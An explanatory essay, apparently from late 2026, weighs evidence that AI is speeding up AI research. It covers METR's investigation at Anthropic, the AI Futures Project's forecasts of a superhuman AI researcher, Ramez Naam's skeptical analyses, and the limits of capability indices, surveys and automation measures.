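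By August, the group preferred to forecast from coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, subtract 1 from the uplift, estimate how long the remainder takes to double, and extend the trend. For example, if engineers now work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the remainder is 0.5, and the next three doublings bring the uplift to 2, 3 and 5. This method depends heavily on the current uplift, which is hard to measure. The group's forecast dates moved only slightly that month.

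### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The larger change followed a report that METR published on November 5, 2026. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They interviewed staff and reviewed internal data, including test scores of unreleased models.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Since October 2025, the score Anthropic uses to track its models, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Taking other evidence into account, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if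 the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Staff said that AI mostly assisted them and rarely contributed entirely on its own. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

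In informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR gave the polls very little weight, because respondents put little effort into their answers and because making individuals faster doesn't speed up a company by the same factor.

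METR also listed reasons to doubt its own estimate, summarized in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. But the estimate could turn out too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

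Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish said that publishing it would show other companies how to go faster. Mother Jones reports that critics have questioned how well METR can act as a check on Anthropic when it depends on the company for access. Anthropic doesn't seem to have exaggerated its progress, although it was preparing to sell shares to the public and rapid progress would appeal to investors. METR thought that the company's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

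Anthropic's later estimates were close to METR's. Mowshowitz cites a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

### Forecasts after the report

The AI Futures Project responded within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that, if METR is right, AI alone has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's 1.9 to 1 gives about the same figure. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making staff 1.7 times as productive, since progress also depends on computing power.

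All of the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, gave the superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

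The group used several methods, which produced the following dates.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extending the growth of AI's "research taste" (its judgment about what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
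| Using only those runs of the group's own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates are close, but the methods are far from independent. Most of them use data from Anthropic or METR's estimate of the acceleration, so an error in either would move several dates. The last method gave later dates when the forecasters also required it to match a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026.

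The group's model had also given less than a 4% chance to a speedup of at least 1.7 times by November, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions. Lifland and colleagues tried to find out why the model was wrong but reached no firm conclusion. A surprise this large is a reason to doubt the model, but also to check METR's estimate before basing new forecasts on it.

Others were less surprised or less convinced. Mowshowitz thought people should have reacted months earlier to what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. He still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" of a catastrophe within six months.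 Mother Jones describes his view as an outlier even among people who worry about such risks.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

The technology writer Ramez Naam argued against an imminent explosion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), published two months before METR's report. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects it to eventually do so without human help. But he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, because improving AI has diminishing returns. He adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

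Cunningham and his colleagues calibrate the gap as smaller. On a logarithmic scale, their main estimate implies that the loop would have to be about 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself. With Anthropic's lower estimate of its own overall speedup, the loop would have to be at least 4 times as strong, which is close to the bottom of Naam's range. These estimates also predate METR's report, so the gap may be smaller now.

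*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) is Naam's reply to people who expect large numbers of AI agents to make up for the limits of each one. He finds that running more agents in parallel solves many problems sooner, but that the benefit often shrinks very quickly on harder problems. He notes that the data are limited, and today's agents may cooperate worse than later ones will.

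The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last, according to the blogger Noah Smith's summary in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), adds that in Garicano and Imas's analysis, more spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, though the analysis leaves open how much came from AI.

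This is consistent with METR's analysis, because METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute. A company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how well METR separated the effects of that spending from AI's contribution, because so much of the analysis is redacted.

On the other side, Smith quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research is a lot like mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving a famous open problem in about three years. If he is right, AI could become good at research just as suddenly. The comparison works best for AI research whose results can be checked reliably.

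### Why the field's trend has barely changed

The best AI scores across the industry have so far risen only slightly faster than before, though one might expect a clearer change if AI has nearly doubled Anthropic's pace. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 16 points a year, compared with 14 to 15 before. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (ixbt.com, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a similar rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of the index, while Epoch AI put the rate since late 2024 at 14.

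That is an increase of about 17%, and it could easily be noise. For example, Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Over a single year, a two-point error in the first or last score could account for the whole difference between 14 and 16 points.

The small change in the field and the large one at Anthropic can both be real. Naam points out that Anthropic's released models spent much of this period catching up with the best ones. While a company catches up, its scores rise quickly even if the leading score keeps growing at its usual rate. METR's figure also includes unreleased models, which a public index does not cover.

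Once Anthropic has caught up, a sustained doubling of its pace should also make the leading scores rise faster, provided that it releases the models. If it releases them and the leading scores don't rise faster, the doubling was probably temporary or limited to tasks that Anthropic's own index covers.

### Test tasks and real tasks

For years, forecasters used METR's time horizon more than any other measure. It measures how long a task a model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%, where a task's length is the time a skilled person would need. By 2026 the best models were close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that METR has few tasks long enough to test them, because such tasks are expensive to build and validate, and that this makes the newest results especially noisy. METR now considers measurements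 above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Its chart can therefore show rapid growth up to early 2026, but not whether growth has sped up since.

Some forecasters use other scores to extend METR's time-horizon measurements. Among models METR has tested, the time horizon roughly doubles with every five points on Epoch AI's index. By this rule, GPT-6 Astra should complete 11-hour tasks 80% of the time. This estimate assumes that the relationship holds for longer tasks than anyone has measured.

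Naam compares these projections with records from inside AI companies. In the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's agents reached 80% success only on research tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. Using November's data and adjusting for unclear requests and faulty tools, he gets 16 minutes for OpenAI and about 9 for Google. The index's projections are 33 and 41 times as long.

Part of the gap arises because METR defines task length as the time a generally skilled programmer would take, and an expert who knows the field can be up to 10 times faster. Naam considers the remaining gap very large and says it widened between June and October.

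OpenAI's figures show improvement at lower reliability that an observer who looks only at the 80% level could miss. Its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

The 80% level is hard to reach because agents fail even at very short tasks, perhaps because some requests are unclear. In the data Naam used in September, agents completed only 86% of tasks under 15 minutes on their own, so the success rate can drop only six points on longer tasks before it falls below 80%. Naam tries to correct for this, but his correction is partly guesswork.

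Which level matters more depends on the claim. An agent that succeeds half the time can save a researcher a lot of work if its mistakes are easy to spot. Research without people requires high reliability. If a project needs ten steps in a row and each succeeds 80% of the time, the project succeeds only about 11% of the time unless the agent can find and fix its own mistakes. OpenAI's data are therefore good evidence both of growing assistance and of how far its agents were from autonomy in October.

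The success rates are an imperfect measure of how quickly the models improved. According to ixbt.com, OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Success would rise even with the same model if researchers learned to delegate the tasks agents are good at, while the figures would understate the improvement if they started delegating harder tasks. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models.

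More activity doesn't necessarily mean faster progress either. Agents' working time per OpenAI researcher grew 11-fold, to the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per day. OpenAI had cautioned in its September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), that overall progress would probably not keep up with such measures of activity, because AI research has many other bottlenecks. Some of the recent work may also not be in a released model yet.

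### When Claude "leads"

Anthropic has published another measure, the R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of its research and development work AI carries out. Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% by August. Naam notes that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks but completed none fully autonomously. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so any errors they made would affect the result.

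The index shows how the division of labor between people and Claude is changing, which helps in judging claims of autonomy, but it doesn't measure the pace of progress. Claude could lead a task that a person would have finished just as quickly, or lead many small tasks while people do the few that determine how good the next model will be. According to McCandlish's statement, METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

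Extrapolating from so short a series is also risky. If one treats February's figure as 1%, a straight line reaches 100% in early 2028, while constant percentage growth reaches it in November 2026. Both dates are probably wrong, because the last tasks to automate may be much harder than the first. Even at 100%, people might still supervise everything.

### Separating AI's contribution from the rest

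AI could be contributing a lot to progress even if the trend stays steady. Suppose growth on the capability index would have slowed from 15 points a year to 10 without AI's help, because ideas were getting harder to find or companies could no longer add chips as quickly. If AI made research raise the index 1.5 times as fast, growth would stay at 15 points a year. The chart would show no acceleration, even though AI produced a third of the progress. This is a realistic possibility, since Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and staff to slow.

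The opposite mistake is just as easy. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, almost exactly the acceleration that METR later found at Anthropic. But Epoch AI links the earlier one to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and to more use of reinforcement learning. People could have invented and scaled up these methods without AI doing any of the research. (METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so it did not simply measure the same acceleration again.)

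After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Benjamin Todd, who founded the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) that an acceleration might have begun but that it was too early to tell. He noted that Mythos was one data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. METR's later work makes the compute explanation less likely for Anthropic's acceleration as a whole.

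METR has tried to measure AI's contribution directly by comparing software developers' work with and without it. In early 2025, METR found that AI made tasks take 19% longer. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for some of the same developers, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For newly recruited developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, and the confidence interval also included zero.

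METR thinks AI was probably speeding up developers by late 2025, but it no longer trusts the experiment to measure the size of the effect. If the developers who benefit most refuse to work without AI, or leave out the tasks where it helps most, the results understate the benefit. A similar experiment at an AI laboratory would be even harder, because the company would have to make some of its researchers work without their best tools. The Decoder reports that METR would consider such an experiment extremely informative.

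Much of the evidence comes from surveys, and the answers depend heavily on the question. In METR's survey of AI use (2026), the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but increasing the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, that answer means a team of 60 with agents is worth as much as a team of 100 without them, so having agents is equivalent to adding about 67% more staff. That is a large benefit, but far less than the twelvefold productivity that Anthropic's staff reported.

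The amount of code is also hard to interpret. Thomas Kwa of METR applied standard economic models to Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled its researchers' effective output (Kwa, 2026). But he assumes that each line is as useful and as concise as before, and he notes that others at METR disagree. If AI writes longer programs for the same job, the true gain is smaller.

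### What frequent releases show

Companies also point to how often they release models, as Kavukcuoglu did, but more frequent releases may just be smaller updates. Frequent releases can also distort a capability index. Suppose a laboratory's internal models improve by a steady 15 points a year. If it releases a model every six months, its best public model is on average three months, or about 3.8 points, behind its internal one. If it switches to monthly releases, the average gap falls to two weeks, or about 0.6 points. The public score therefore gains about 3 extra points during the switch and then returns to its old growth rate, although the research is no faster.

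Epoch AI addresses this problem when it tests for acceleration. One method draws a line between successive record scores instead of treating the best score as constant until the next release. Epoch AI also compares several ways of selecting models, including one that leaves out minor variants, and reports that its main conclusions hold for all of them.

A better comparison for a single company would use the dates when it finished training each model and the computing power and staff time each one required. METR had access to much of this information at Anthropic. Google has not published a comparable record for Gemini.
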